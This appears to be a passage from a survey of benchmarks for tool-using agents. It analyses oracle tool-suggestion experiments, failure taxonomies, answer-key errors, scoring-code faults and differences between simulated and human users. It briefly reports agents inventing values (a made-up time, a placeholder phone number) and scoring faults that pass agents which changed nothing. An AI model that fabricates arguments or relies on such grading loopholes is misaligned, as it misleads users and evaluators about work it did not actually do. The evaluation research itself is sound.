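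The estimate can be too low because some failures have two causes. Suppose the agent serving Mei Davis chooses an exchange instead of a return and would have entered the wrong item either way. The episode would still fail if the agent were told to use the return tool, so it isn't counted in the gain.

It can also be too high, because the name of the correct tool reveals more than which tool to use. An agent told to call `return_delivered_order_items` next also learns that it has looked up enough information and that the policy allows the return. If the oracle never names `cancel_reservation`, the agent gets a strong hint that it should refuse the cancellation.

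The Oracle Plan mode of τ²-bench is a related experiment, but its plan gives the agent both the tools and their arguments, so it can't separate the effects of the two.

### ToolSandbox, a test for phone assistants

The clearest oracle experiment uses *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Apple. An agent operates a simulated phone with 34 tools for contacts, messages, reminders, settings, weather and the like, and GPT-4o plays the phone's owner in 1,032 scenarios. The agent has no company policy to follow, but some tools depend on the phone's settings. For instance, the agent can't send a message without cellular service, and can't turn on cellular service in low battery mode.

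The benchmark gives partial credit for milestones, which are events that must happen. Suppose the owner wants to text a friend while cellular service is off. The scenario has four milestones:

- Cellular service is on.
- The agent has searched the contacts with the correct arguments.
- After both of these, the agent has called `send_message` with the correct arguments.
- The phone's message database then contains a message to the right number with roughly the right text.

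For each milestone, the scoring program finds the turn that matches it best and rates the match from 0 to 1. The matches must follow the required order. The milestone score, $\text{score}_{M+}$, is the average of these ratings. An agent that finds the friend's number but gives up when the message fails has reached one of four milestones, so it scores about 0.25 if the others earn no partial credit. An agent that stopped partway like this would score 0 on τ-bench.

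Some scenarios also have minefields, which are events that must not happen. Matching one sets the whole score to zero:

$$\text{score} = \text{score}_{M+} \times \mathbb{1}[\text{score}_{M-} = 0]$$

The last factor is 1 if the agent matches no minefield and 0 otherwise. Minefields mostly test whether an agent recognizes an impossible task. In one scenario, the agent needs the current time but has no tool that provides it. GPT-4 made up a time and used it to calculate a time difference, so it scored 0.

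### The gain from the correct tool

Hwang, Xuan and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use*, ran the oracle experiment to test a kind of agent memory that records which tool followed which in earlier successful runs. In the version they studied most closely, H-EPM, a program uses this record to suggest two tools for the next step in a line of text after the latest message. The agent can ignore the suggestion. H-EPM also gives the agent a tool for summarizing the task so far.

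In the oracle version, the correct tool replaces H-EPM's suggestions. Three open models attempted 207 scenarios three times each:

| Version | Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-E4B-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0.545 | 0.579 | 0.588 |
| Correct tool suggested | 0.682 | 0.643 | 0.666 |
| Share of missing score recovered | 30% | 15% | 19% |
| H-EPM's own suggestions | 0.603 | 0.620 | 0.554 |
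| Random tools suggested | 0.571 | 0.663 | 0.553 |
| Summary tool, no suggestions | 0.602 | 0.633 | 0.598 |
| Instruction to keep trying, no memory | 0.594 | 0.645 | 0.621 |

Giving Mistral the correct tool raised its score from 0.545 to 0.682. This gain of 0.137 closed 30% of the 0.455 gap to a perfect score of 1. The gains are statistically significant for all three models, but most of the gap remains.

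The oracle version also has the summary tool, so the version with this tool but no suggestions is a better comparison than the ordinary agent. Relative to that version, giving the agent the correct tool recovers 20% of the missing score for Mistral, 17% for gemma and only 3% for gpt-oss-20b.

Counting whole scenarios makes the oracle look more useful. Hwang and colleagues call a scenario a success if its average score is above 0.55. Among scenarios that had every needed tool, the oracle version succeeded in 43 of the 73 that the ordinary agent had failed with Mistral, 29 of 70 with gpt-oss-20b and 40 of 79 with gemma. The summary tool without suggestions succeeded in 27 of 72, 23 of 75 and 25 of 80 previously failed scenarios for the same three models, so the correct suggestion raised the success rate by about 11 to 21 percentage points. These counts exclude any scenarios that went from success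 to failure.

### What still fails

Hwang and colleagues read the scenarios that failed even with the correct tool suggested and classified them by the decision that caused the failure:

| Kind of failure | Mistral | gpt-oss-20b | gemma | All | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No call where one was needed | 10 | 35 | 14 | 59 | 43% |
| A call where none was due | 14 | 3 | 5 | 22 | 16% |
| Wrong tool | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 4% |
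| Right tool too early | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 5% |
| Wrong arguments | 19 | 9 | 16 | 44 | 32% |
| Total | 49 | 48 | 41 | 138 | 100% |

Hwang and colleagues left out another 10 scenarios that failed only because of the final reply to the user. Including them would bring the total to 148 failures in 621 scenarios, and wrong tools would still account for 4%.

The 4% covers only failures that remain after the agent is given the correct tool. It doesn't measure how often the ordinary agent chose the wrong tool, and there is no such breakdown for that agent. The table also lists giving up without a call separately from choosing the wrong tool. If giving up counts as a wrong choice, wrong choices make up 87 of the 138 failures, or 63%.

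The classification may also understate argument errors. A failure that fits more than one kind is counted under the earliest of four decisions: whether to call a tool, which tool to call, when to call it and with what arguments. If an agent makes up a value when it should have asked the user, the failure is therefore counted as "a call where none was due". And because the success threshold is 0.55, an agent that misses one of four milestones through a wrong argument still succeeds, so the table doesn't include its mistake.

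The paper includes several failures from H-EPM runs, where the tool suggestions came from the memory rather than the oracle. Asked how many days remain until Christmas, an agent correctly reads the current date in September 2026. It then picks the right search tool but searches for Christmas 2024, and tells the user to wait 622 days. In another run, the user says only "Add a reminder for tomorrow 5PM". The agent should ask what the reminder is for, but H-EPM suggests `add_reminder`, and the agent saves one with the text "Reminder".

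The first of these mistakes is in a lookup and the second is in a write. Hwang and colleagues don't count the two kinds separately, so it's unclear which accounts for more of the 44 argument failures.

### Random suggestions and an instruction to keep trying

The gpt-oss-20b model scored 0.663 with random tool suggestions and 0.643 with the oracle's correct ones. The difference is small enough to be chance, since this model's scores vary quite a bit between runs, but the result suggests that gpt-oss-20b gained little from being told the correct tool. Mistral and gemma did clearly better with the correct tool than with a random one.

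The agents can also find the right tool without help. Hwang and colleagues examined 86 decisive turns in scenarios that Mistral solved with H-EPM but not without it. H-EPM suggested the right tool in only 30% of these turns. In another 50%, the agent called the right tool even though the suggestion was wrong. In one such scenario, a user asks for cellular service on a phone in low battery mode. H-EPM suggests the location and Wi-Fi settings, but the agent turns on cellular service anyway. Without H-EPM, the agent turned off low battery mode and then replied to the user, apparently without trying the cellular setting again.

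This led Hwang and colleagues to suspect that H-EPM mostly helps because the agent makes more calls. To test this, they gave the ordinary agent a simple instruction to try the available tools before giving up and, if a call failed, to fix whatever the call depended on and repeat it. The instruction helped about as much as H-EPM for Mistral and more for the other two models, with almost no overhead. It matched the oracle for gpt-oss-20b, which makes sense because that model's most common failure was making no call.

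In the scenarios that gpt-oss-20b solved only when given the oracle, it made 2.5 times as many tool calls as it had without the oracle. Solving a task usually takes more calls than giving up on it, so this increase is weaker evidence than the effect of the instruction. The instruction changed the agent's persistence without specifying which tool to use.

Advice about situations also worked well. Hwang and colleagues had each model extract short lessons from earlier runs, such as looking up the current date before calculating with it. With these lessons and the instruction to keep trying, Mistral scored 0.671, gpt-oss-20b 0.675 and gemma 0.640. Mistral and gemma came close to their oracle scores, and gpt-oss-20b exceeded its own, although nobody told the agents which tool was correct.

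Pushing an agent to continue can also do harm. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* tested a program that waits until a model stops making calls, then removes its last message, lists what the tools have done so far and has the model try again. On BFCL's base conversations, this raised Qwen3-8B's score by 11.5 points but lowered ToolACE-2-8B's by 21 points, because the second attempt led to calls that damaged a correct state. In customer service, the extra call could be a refund that the policy forbids.

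### A small model with a better tool chooser

An experiment with a different design suggests the opposite. Kadekodi, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied models small enough to run on a personal computer in *AgentFlux*. They split each step into two requests to a language model, one for the tool's name and one for its arguments. Each request could go to the small model Qwen-2.5-7B or to the much stronger GPT-5-mini. The agents worked on 50 file-management tasks with 12 tools.

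| Model that chooses the tool | Model that enters the arguments | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B | 16.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 28.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 88.5% |

A better tool chooser alone adds 44.8 points, while better arguments alone add only 12.8. Better arguments add more once the tool choices are good, raising the score from 60.8% to 88.5% (27.7 points), because good arguments can't help much when they go to the wrong tool. The strongest pair scores 72.5 points higher than the weakest. Averaged over the two possible orders of improvement, the chooser accounts for about 52 of those points and the arguments for about 20.

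GPT-5-mini chooses tools better but, unlike an oracle, not perfectly, so perfect choices could produce larger gains. By the measure used for the ToolSandbox results, GPT-5-mini's choices recovered 53% of Qwen's missing score, compared with 15% to 30% for the oracle on ToolSandbox.

One reason for the difference is probably that the chooser in AgentFlux does more. An AgentFlux run ends when the model makes no further tool call, so the model that picks the next tool presumably also decides when to stop. If so, GPT-5-mini prevents Qwen from giving up early, a failure that Hwang and colleagues count separately and that a suggestion alone often can't prevent.

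Another result from Kadekodi and colleagues supports this explanation. When they put the tool names and arguments directly into the request, Qwen's score rose only from 16% to 22%. So Qwen's main problem can't have been identifying the tools the task needed. It apparently had more trouble working through the steps and picking the next tool each time.

The score also favors choosing the right tool, because GPT-5, the judge model, determines which tool calls the task requires and measures how many of them the agent made. Correct arguments would probably matter more on τ-bench, which gives no partial credit. Qwen-2.5-7B was also one of the weakest models tested. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of about the same size, scored 42.4% on the same tasks without help, and GPT-5-mini scored 88.4%.

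### Choosing from hundreds of tools

Longer lists of tools make the choice harder. Adding 18 tools from two office applications to the 12 file tools lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's score in *AgentFlux* from 16% to 10.4%. Garimella and colleagues tested much longer lists with six models of about 4 billion parameters or fewer. Apart from the correct tool, each list is a random selection. The table gives the average percentage of calls that passed on the first attempt, for requests from three collections:

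| Tools listed | BFCL | Glaive | Tool-Call-Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71.8 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| 50 | 27.2 | 61.5 | 64.0 |
| 100 | 13.0 | 23.8 | 19.3 |
| 500 | 7.2 | 22.4 | 10.3 |
| 3,000 | – | 26.8 | – |

When the list of tools is longer, more calls fail the first check because the model names a tool that isn't on the list or names none. This check comes before parameters and values matter. On average, about a third of first attempts failed it.

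However, the check doesn't test whether a listed tool is the right one. Garimella and colleagues also let the models retry up to 15 times, with only the word "No" as feedback. After the retries, nearly all calls in two of the three collections named a listed tool, as did 88% in Glaive. But agreement with the reference calls, measured separately on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.51 to 0.54.

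Truncated prompts may also have contributed to the size of the drop. For lists of 100 tools or more, the average prompt length is exactly 8,192 tokens in two collections and just below that in the third. A list of 500 tools should be far longer than a list of 100, so the prompts probably reached a fixed limit and lost part of the list. If so, the correct tool was often missing from the prompt. This would also explain why the Glaive results barely change between 100 and 3,000 tools.

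Small models probably struggle with long tool lists, as the smaller test in *AgentFlux* suggests, but the numbers from Garimella and colleagues may make the problem look worse than it is. Most customer-service benchmarks have much shorter lists. τ²-bench has 13 to 16 tools in each domain, according to *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026). The banking tasks in τ³-bench come closer, with 65 tools.

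### Knowing the right tool and using it too soon

A small model can be very good at choosing a tool and still call it at the wrong moment. *StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 300 pairs of situations that differ in one condition. In one situation, the model has everything it needs for a call, and in the other, it lacks a value that only the user can supply. The model responded four times to each situation.

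When the value needed for the function call was available, Qwen3-8B picked the right function in more than 97% of responses. When the value was missing, the model mentioned this in its written reasoning in 95% of responses but asked the user for it in only 65%. In one example, a user wants to set up two-factor authentication but doesn't give a phone number. The model's reasoning ends with a decision to ask for it, but the model then calls `setup2FA` with the number "+1234567890".

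An oracle that named `setup2FA` would not prevent this mistake, because the model had already picked the right function. It might even encourage the model to make the call before it has the number.

A second set of 300 pairs used values that the model could look up itself. Qwen3-8B chose the lookup in 75.2% of responses where it needed one, and the right function in 96.9% of responses where it already had the value. Confusion about tools may therefore explain little of why agents skip lookups before changing a database. These tests check the type of response and the function but not the argument values, so a response could pass if it called the right function with the wrong order number.

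Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues then trained the model on such pairs. It earned a reward for finishing the task, and a second signal compared the two situations. For each token $y_t$ that the model wrote, a fixed copy of the original model $\pi_0$ estimated how likely the token was in the actual situation $h$ and in its counterpart $\tilde{h}$:

$$r_t = \text{clip}\left(\log \pi_0(y_t \mid h) - \log \pi_0(y_t \mid \tilde{h}),\ -1,\ 1\right)$$

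The fixed copy also receives the text written so far and a description of the proper course of action, though the formula omits both. If the phone number is missing, words that propose asking for it tend to get a positive value, and words that assume it is known tend to get a negative one. The clip limits each token's influence so that none dominates.

After training, the model asked the user in 83.2% of the responses that mentioned a missing value, up from 68.8%. Its accuracy in choosing functions did not improve (97.7% before training, 97.1% after), but its score on BFCL's multi-turn conversations still rose from 45.5% to 55.2%. Most of that gain came from the new training situations and the reward for finished tasks, which together raised the score to 53.0% without the second signal.

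The trained model also gave up less often after an error. In one BFCL conversation, the user wants to start a car, and the tool returns an error because the doors must be locked first. The original model reports the problem and asks whether to lock them. The trained model locks the doors, tries again, presses the brake pedal when the tool requires that too, and starts the engine. The original model made no call right after the error and then failed in 11.6% of turns with a tool error, compared with 2.7% for the trained model.

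### Calling, asking, refusing and confirming

*Calibration is the Bottleneck* (September 2026) separates the decision to make a tool call from the quality of the call. It sorts an agent's responses into four kinds of action: calling a tool, asking for information, refusing, and asking for confirmation. For each group of tasks, it compares the percentage of conversations in which the agent takes the required kind of action at least once with the percentage that pass.

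If passing required that kind of action, the pass rate could not exceed the share of conversations in which the agent takes it. If the pass rate is higher, the scoring lets some conversations pass without the action. If it is much lower, the agent usually takes the right kind of action but gets the details wrong.

On BFCL's base conversations, nearly all models make tool calls in almost every conversation, but their pass rates range from 6.5% to 82.5%. Qwen3-8B, for example, makes a call in 99.5% of conversations but passes 48.5%. When a model makes a call and still fails, it has chosen the wrong tool, passed the wrong arguments or lost track of the task, and the method doesn't separate these causes.

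The results for τ²-bench's retail tasks look like this, in percent:

| Model | Tasks that need calls: made the reference calls | Passed | Tasks that need a question: asked | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.8 | 86.6 | 100 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.9 | 81.2 | 100 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.4 | 44.6 | 100 | 32.1 |
| xLAM-2-8b | 0.0 | 4.5 | 100 | 3.6 |
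| Hammer-2.1-7B | 0.0 | 4.5 | 17.9 | 3.6 |

The first column uses the strict comparison with the reference calls, which also rejects harmless differences in lookups. GPT-5 passes many retail tasks with calls that differ from the reference calls.

Qwen3-14B asked a question in all 28 retail tasks that require one but passed only 46.4% of them, which is clearer evidence that the failures happen later. However, the requirement is easy to meet, since any question during the conversation counts and a retail agent usually has to ask who the customer is.

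The comparison is weakest on refusals because it includes only the refusal tasks whose answer keys contain no tool calls, 7 in airline and 2 in retail. Kang and colleagues found 24 airline tasks in which the agent should refuse, many of them after looking something up. On the 7 airline tasks, GPT-5 always refused and Qwen3-8B refused only once.

The confirmation check covers each write separately. GPT-5 almost always obtained the customer's consent, but only 56% of its airline writes were in episodes that passed, compared with 93% in retail. Consent was often not enough for an episode to pass at the airline, where the policy may forbid a change the customer wants. The other 44% of airline writes weren't necessarily wrong, because one bad write fails the whole episode, even if its other writes are correct.

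xLAM-2-8b and Hammer-2.1-7B never reached a single write in either domain, so a better choice of arguments for a refund would not have helped them.

### When the choice of tool is the bottleneck

The choice of tool matters most for weak models that have to plan several steps, and probably for small models with long lists of tools. In *AgentFlux*, letting a stronger model choose the tool helped more than any improvement in the arguments.

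With a stronger model and a short list of tools, the main problems are different. *TabAgent* (2026), a study of small programs that preselect tools for an agent, examines 416 τ²-bench episodes, mostly by GPT-5.2. It attributes the failures mainly to arguments and policy steps rather than tool choice. This agrees with the 2024 review of GPT-4o's failures on τ-bench and with *StateAlign*, where even an 8-billion-parameter model nearly always picked the right function once it had the necessary information.

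Hwang and colleagues ran the oracle only on three open models, so the evidence for the latest commercial models is indirect. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.724 and 0.701 on ToolSandbox without help, and H-EPM's suggestions raised each score by 0.001. Those suggestions were often wrong, so these small gains don't show how much the correct tool would have raised the scores.

Giving an agent the correct write tool doesn't help if the agent runs out of steps before it begins to make changes. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* reports that this happened in nearly half of Qwen3.5-9B's runs on τ²-bench's telecom tasks. An oracle could help in those runs only by shortening the search for the fault, for example by naming the right lookups early on.

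## Errors in answer keys, scoring code and simulated users

An agent can choose the right tool and enter the right values but still fail because of an error in the benchmark. The answer key may require something the policy forbids, the scoring code may read the wrong database, or the simulated customer may behave unrealistically. τ-bench scores the final database, so a wrong answer key usually contains a wrong write, and some recorded write failures may be benchmark errors.

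### Answer keys that break the policy

Mei Davis has a second task, in which the correct solution includes exchanging her office chair. The original answer key lists the same item, 8069050545, as both the chair she returns and its replacement. The shop's policy requires an exchange to be for a different version of the product, so an agent that picked another chair ended with a database that didn't match the key and failed. Cuadron and colleagues found this error while preparing τ-bench Verified, their corrected version of the retail and airline tasks, in which the replacement is item 3609437808.

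The answer key for one airline task requires a database write that the policy forbids. A customer complains about a delay but doesn't want to change or cancel the flight. The policy allows a compensation certificate only after a change or cancellation, yet the key includes a $150 certificate, so an agent can pass only by breaking the policy.

Cuadron and colleagues list corrections to the reference actions of 24 of the 50 airline tasks and 18 of the 115 retail tasks. Sorted by what was wrong, they look like this:

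| Error in the original key | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Contained a write that wasn't due | 7 | 2 |
| Left out a write that was due | 4 | 0 |
| Contained the wrong write or wrong values | 7 | 6 |
| Accepted only one of several valid solutions | 5 | 8 |
| Concerned only lookups or calculations | 1 | 2 |

Of the 42 corrections, 39 concern writes. Some of these corrections probably don't affect scores. In six of the eight retail tasks in the fourth row, the only change to the key is to allow the same writes in a different order, which should produce the same final database.

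At least one correction is debatable. An airline customer says someone already approved a cancellation by phone. In the original key, the agent looks up the reservation and doesn't change it, but in the corrected key the agent cancels it, and the explanation for the correction relies mainly on the customer's claim. An agent that believes such claims without checking would now pass, although Kang and colleagues used similar claims to test whether an agent could resist a lying customer.

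Many customer instructions (31 in airline and 53 in retail) were also too vague. For example, one mentions only "the credit card", although the customer has two and the answer key accepts only one.

### How many failures disappear

Correcting the tasks removed many of the airline failures. The table shows success rates without the SABER safeguard, and how much of each model's original failure rate disappeared:

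| Model | Airline, original → corrected | Failures removed | Retail, original → corrected | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% → 78.9% | 61% | 77.1% → 81.4% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% → 72.1% | 43% | 73.3% → 82.3% | 34% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% → 58.5% | 18% | 64.3% → 66.9% | 7% |

GPT-5 had the lowest airline score of the three models on the original tasks and the highest on the corrected ones. It had probably been doing what the corrected keys require, while Qwen3 failed many of the same tasks through its own mistakes. The percentages are rough because they come from separate runs. Clearer instructions may also have made some tasks easier.

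Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the errors capped scores at roughly 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.0% on the original airline tasks, right at the estimated limit.

In a second estimate, Princeton HAL's leaderboard *τ-bench (airline, original)* flags 24 of the 50 tasks for problems such as incorrect answer keys, contradictions with the policy and ambiguous descriptions. Its 13 agents solved an average of 44% of all 50 tasks. The average is 62% on the 26 tasks in *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. If both leaderboards cover the same agents and runs, the agents solved only about 25% of the flagged tasks.

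The flagged tasks would then account for nearly two thirds of all failures. But agents would have failed some of them even with a correct key. If agents had failed the flagged tasks only as often as the clean ones, there would have been about a third fewer failures. This estimate assumes the flagged tasks are otherwise no harder than the rest, which may not be true.

### Experts against the official score

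In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 finished tasks from four tool-use benchmarks, with one agent per benchmark. The experts saw the whole conversation, the tool calls and the changes to the database, and settled disagreements by discussion. Their verdict differed from the official result in 92 tasks, or 18.5%.

| Benchmark | Tasks reviewed | Wrong results | Share |
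|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

The two MCP benchmarks use language models as judges. The customer-service benchmark was the most accurate, but about one in ten of its results was still wrong. In eight of its 11 errors, it failed the agent, Kimi K2.6, on a task the agent had completed, and in the other three it passed the agent on a task it had failed. Correcting all 11 would raise the agent's score by five tasks, or about 4.5 percentage points.

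In one of the false failures, a customer wants to cancel two flight reservations and asks for the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two reservations remain, for $402 and $306, and the agent answers $708. All five expected tool calls match and the final database is correct, but the episode fails because the scoring program searches the agent's message for "1628", a total that includes reservations the customer is cancelling. Vaghasiya and colleagues list this case under retail, although it is an airline task, so their retail sample may not be purely retail.

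One of the two cancelled reservations, XEHM4B, also appears in the corrections by Cuadron and colleagues, who changed the cabin class in an upgrade. If both corrections concern the same task, the two reviews found different errors in it, so a single round of corrections may miss some errors.

In one of the three false passes, a customer asks to return two orders, and the agent transfers the customer to a human without entering either return. The unchanged database matches the answer key, so the episode passes. The right outcome in such cases isn't always obvious. In similar retail tasks, Cuadron and colleagues removed a return from the key because they thought the agent should make no irreversible changes once the customer asks for a human.

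### Reading the database after it has changed

The scoring code can produce a wrong result even if the key is correct. τ-bench's code works out what the final database should look like by resetting the agent's database and running the reference actions on it. It never restores the agent's version. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) measured what happens when another program then scores the episode again.

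This fault does not affect the first score, because the code takes a fingerprint of the agent's database before the reset. τ-bench's own program uses only that score. Chen's program scored each episode separately after the conversation had ended, when the environment already held the reference solution, so in effect it compared the reference with itself. An agent that changed nothing and said goodbye passed the database check even when the task required a write.

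Chen had collected 4,320 episodes in this way, with four agents on 30 retail tasks. The stored results showed 4,194 passes on the database check. Chen then replayed each agent's tool calls on a clean database, and only 2,883 of those passes remained. All 33,402 tool results from the replay matched the original ones exactly, which suggests that the replay was faithful.

The overall success rate, which also depends on the agent's messages, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. 1,244 episodes changed from success to failure, and none changed the other way. The original results had therefore counted about five of every six failures as successes.

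The fault also distorted the ranking of agents. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest score before the correction, at 98.0%, but dropped to third place with 64.4%. Qwen3.7-Plus fell from 97.7% to 73.1% and took first place, though its lead over second-placed Qwen3.8-Max could be due to chance.

τ²-bench avoids this fault by replaying the agent's calls and the reference actions in separate, fresh environments. Chen notes that replays can still go wrong, for example when a tool's answer depends on the time.

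Chen also tested the check on the agent's messages and found that it accepts a required number inside a longer one. If Mei's agent told her that she would get $154.04 for returning the water bottle, the message would pass because it contains the required string "54.04". To see whether routine tests would catch faults like these, Chen planted errors in the scoring code. The tests detected 54 of the 57 combinations of error and environment in which the error had a visible effect, but none detected the lenient number check.

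### Episodes that nobody graded

Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found a different fault on Princeton's leaderboard, which lists two agent programs that run the same language models on τ-bench's airline tasks. Tool-Calling was written for the benchmark, and Generalist is meant for all kinds of tasks. On the 41 tasks whose answer key contains a lookup or a write, Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower than Tool-Calling across the nine models that ran with both programs.

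τ-bench calculates the score only when an episode formally ends, for instance when the simulated customer sends the stop marker. Generalist often sends a closing message and quits. The customer usually doesn't answer with the marker, so the scoring code never runs, and the leaderboard stores the episode as a failure. The code had graded 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of Generalist's.

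Liu graded the remaining episodes by replaying the agent's calls. Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, and the 13-point gap disappeared. Most of the gain came from tasks whose answer keys contain only lookups, which an agent passes if it doesn't change the database. On tasks that need a write, accuracy rose from 28% to 33%. The fault had therefore exaggerated failures more on lookup-only tasks than on tasks that need a write, although some of the new passes may come from agents that did little.

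The leaderboard's published records also include tool calls that the agent didn't make. When τ-bench runs the reference actions, it adds them to the same list as the agent's own calls. Liu found reference actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of these, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record showed the complete correct solution. Anyone counting writes in these records would credit the agent with the scoring code's writes and could miss many of the agent's omissions.

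The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed both problems in October 2026, along with a third that had doubled the reported cost of many runs. They added warnings to the website, but the published records and scores are unchanged. Liu suggests that leaderboards show the percentage of episodes that were graded. A reader who saw "accuracy 30%, graded 51%" would have known something was wrong.

### Why scores from different releases don't compare

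Corrections make new scores more accurate, but they also make old scores hard to compare with them. EvalScope's *tau3 bench* lists more than 75 task fixes in airline, retail and banking. Its installation instructions also clear up a confusing point about the names, since τ³-bench installs as release 1.0.0 of the τ²-bench software. Liu scored the same recorded conversations with several releases to see how much the scores would move:

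| Release | Change | Effect on existing scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0.0 | New criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks, with the same database and policy | Airline scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 points |
| 1.0.1 | Corrected grading in banking | Scores rose or stayed the same, and some models changed places |
| 1.0.1 | Re-scoring continues when a recorded tool call no longer gives the same result | Four telecom files lost 59 to 82 points because of a separate fault |
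| 2.0.0 | Results appear on a separate leaderboard tab | The leaderboard warns against comparing them with 1.x scores |

The airline update changed the result of 77 of the 800 conversations that Liu re-scored, some from failure to success and some the other way. It also reversed the ranking of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The list of changes mentioned the new task criteria but included no warning that older scores were no longer comparable.

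The banking update came with such a warning, and none of the conversations Liu checked changed from a pass to a failure. The update still moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

A mistake in the re-scoring program caused the large drop in telecom scores. Some telecom runs have no simulated customer, and the agent operates the phone itself. The program identifies these runs by the agent's name, but four files used a slightly different name. For those files, the program rebuilt the environment without the phone's tools, so every recorded change to the phone failed. The program printed warnings but still calculated a score. One file's score fell from 99% to 17%, although the agent's behavior was the same.

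Re-scoring old conversations can't make them fully comparable with new ones, even when the scoring program works. If a release also clarifies what the customer wants, the simulated customer in an old conversation will have followed the vague instruction. A fair comparison needs new runs of both agents on the same release, with the same model playing the customer.

### How simulated customers differ from people

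An agent's score can change considerably depending on which model plays the customer. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the customer model. GPT-4o solved 67.0% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer model may play the customer better, or it may have seen the benchmark during training.

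Seshadri and colleagues then had people play the customer. They chose 18 tasks, three for each number of times the agent had succeeded, from zero to five, in five attempts with a simulated customer. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each received the instructions for four tasks and chatted with the agent, and the scoring stayed the same.

With participants from the United States, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of attempts. The average with simulated customers on these tasks was 50%, because of how the study chose them, so the overall difference is small. But it hides larger differences in both directions:

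| Success with simulated customers | Success with people in the United States |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30.8% |
| 60% | 39.0% |

The average absolute gap across all six levels was 15.1 points. Part of the difference on the hardest tasks may come from how the tasks were selected. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing it five times in a row, so a few tasks probably landed in the hardest group by bad luck. This doesn't explain why people had less success than simulated customers on the tasks in the 60% group.

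The agent also succeeded more often with white speakers of Standard American English (50.6% of attempts) than with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap was nearly 19 percentage points, though one of those groups had only 22 people. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

Simulated customers were more polite and asked more questions than human participants did. The extra questions may help the agent by prompting it to provide information that the score requires. An agent can also fail through no fault of its own when a human participant forgets to mention a request, because the agent won't make the database change that the scoring program expects.

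The simulated customer's language can also affect how often an agent gets stuck, but not in a consistent direction. In Chen's experiments, one agent got stuck in 6.5% of retail episodes when the customer wrote in English and 13.2% when the customer wrote in Chinese. In airline episodes, the rates were 9.7% in English and 4.3% in Chinese.

### Do the errors exaggerate write failures?

Errors in the answer keys probably inflate the number of write failures in the original airline tasks. An agent can be marked as missing a write because it correctly refused a forbidden one that the key includes, or as making a wrong write because the key lists the wrong card or flight. Nearly all the corrections to the keys concern writes, and GPT-5's airline failures fell by more than half on the corrected tasks. The effect is smaller in retail.

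Other faults hide write failures. Chen's second reading passed agents that had made the wrong change or no change, and the reference actions in Princeton's records make agents look more accurate than they were. These faults affect only people who use such a scoring program or count the calls in those records, while the wrong keys affected everyone who ran the original benchmark.

The $1,628 error instead makes the link between writes and failure look weaker than it is, because it causes an episode to be scored as a failure even though every write was correct.

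Cuadron and colleagues ran their regression on the original tasks, and no published version covers the corrected ones. Errors in the answer keys could have biased the result in either direction. When a key wrongly requires a write, an agent that correctly refuses to make it is scored as failing. If the regression compared the agent's actions with the wrong key, it recorded that failure with a missing write, which makes writes look more important to the outcome. If it used the corrected solution but kept the original score, it recorded the failure with no mismatch, which makes writes look less important.

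Some contrast between writes and lookups must remain on the corrected tasks, because the scoring rule is the same. The SABER safeguard helped in most comparisons on those tasks, so at least some of the remaining failures seem to involve real mistakes with writes. But correcting the answer keys can't show how often agents make mistakes in each kind of call.
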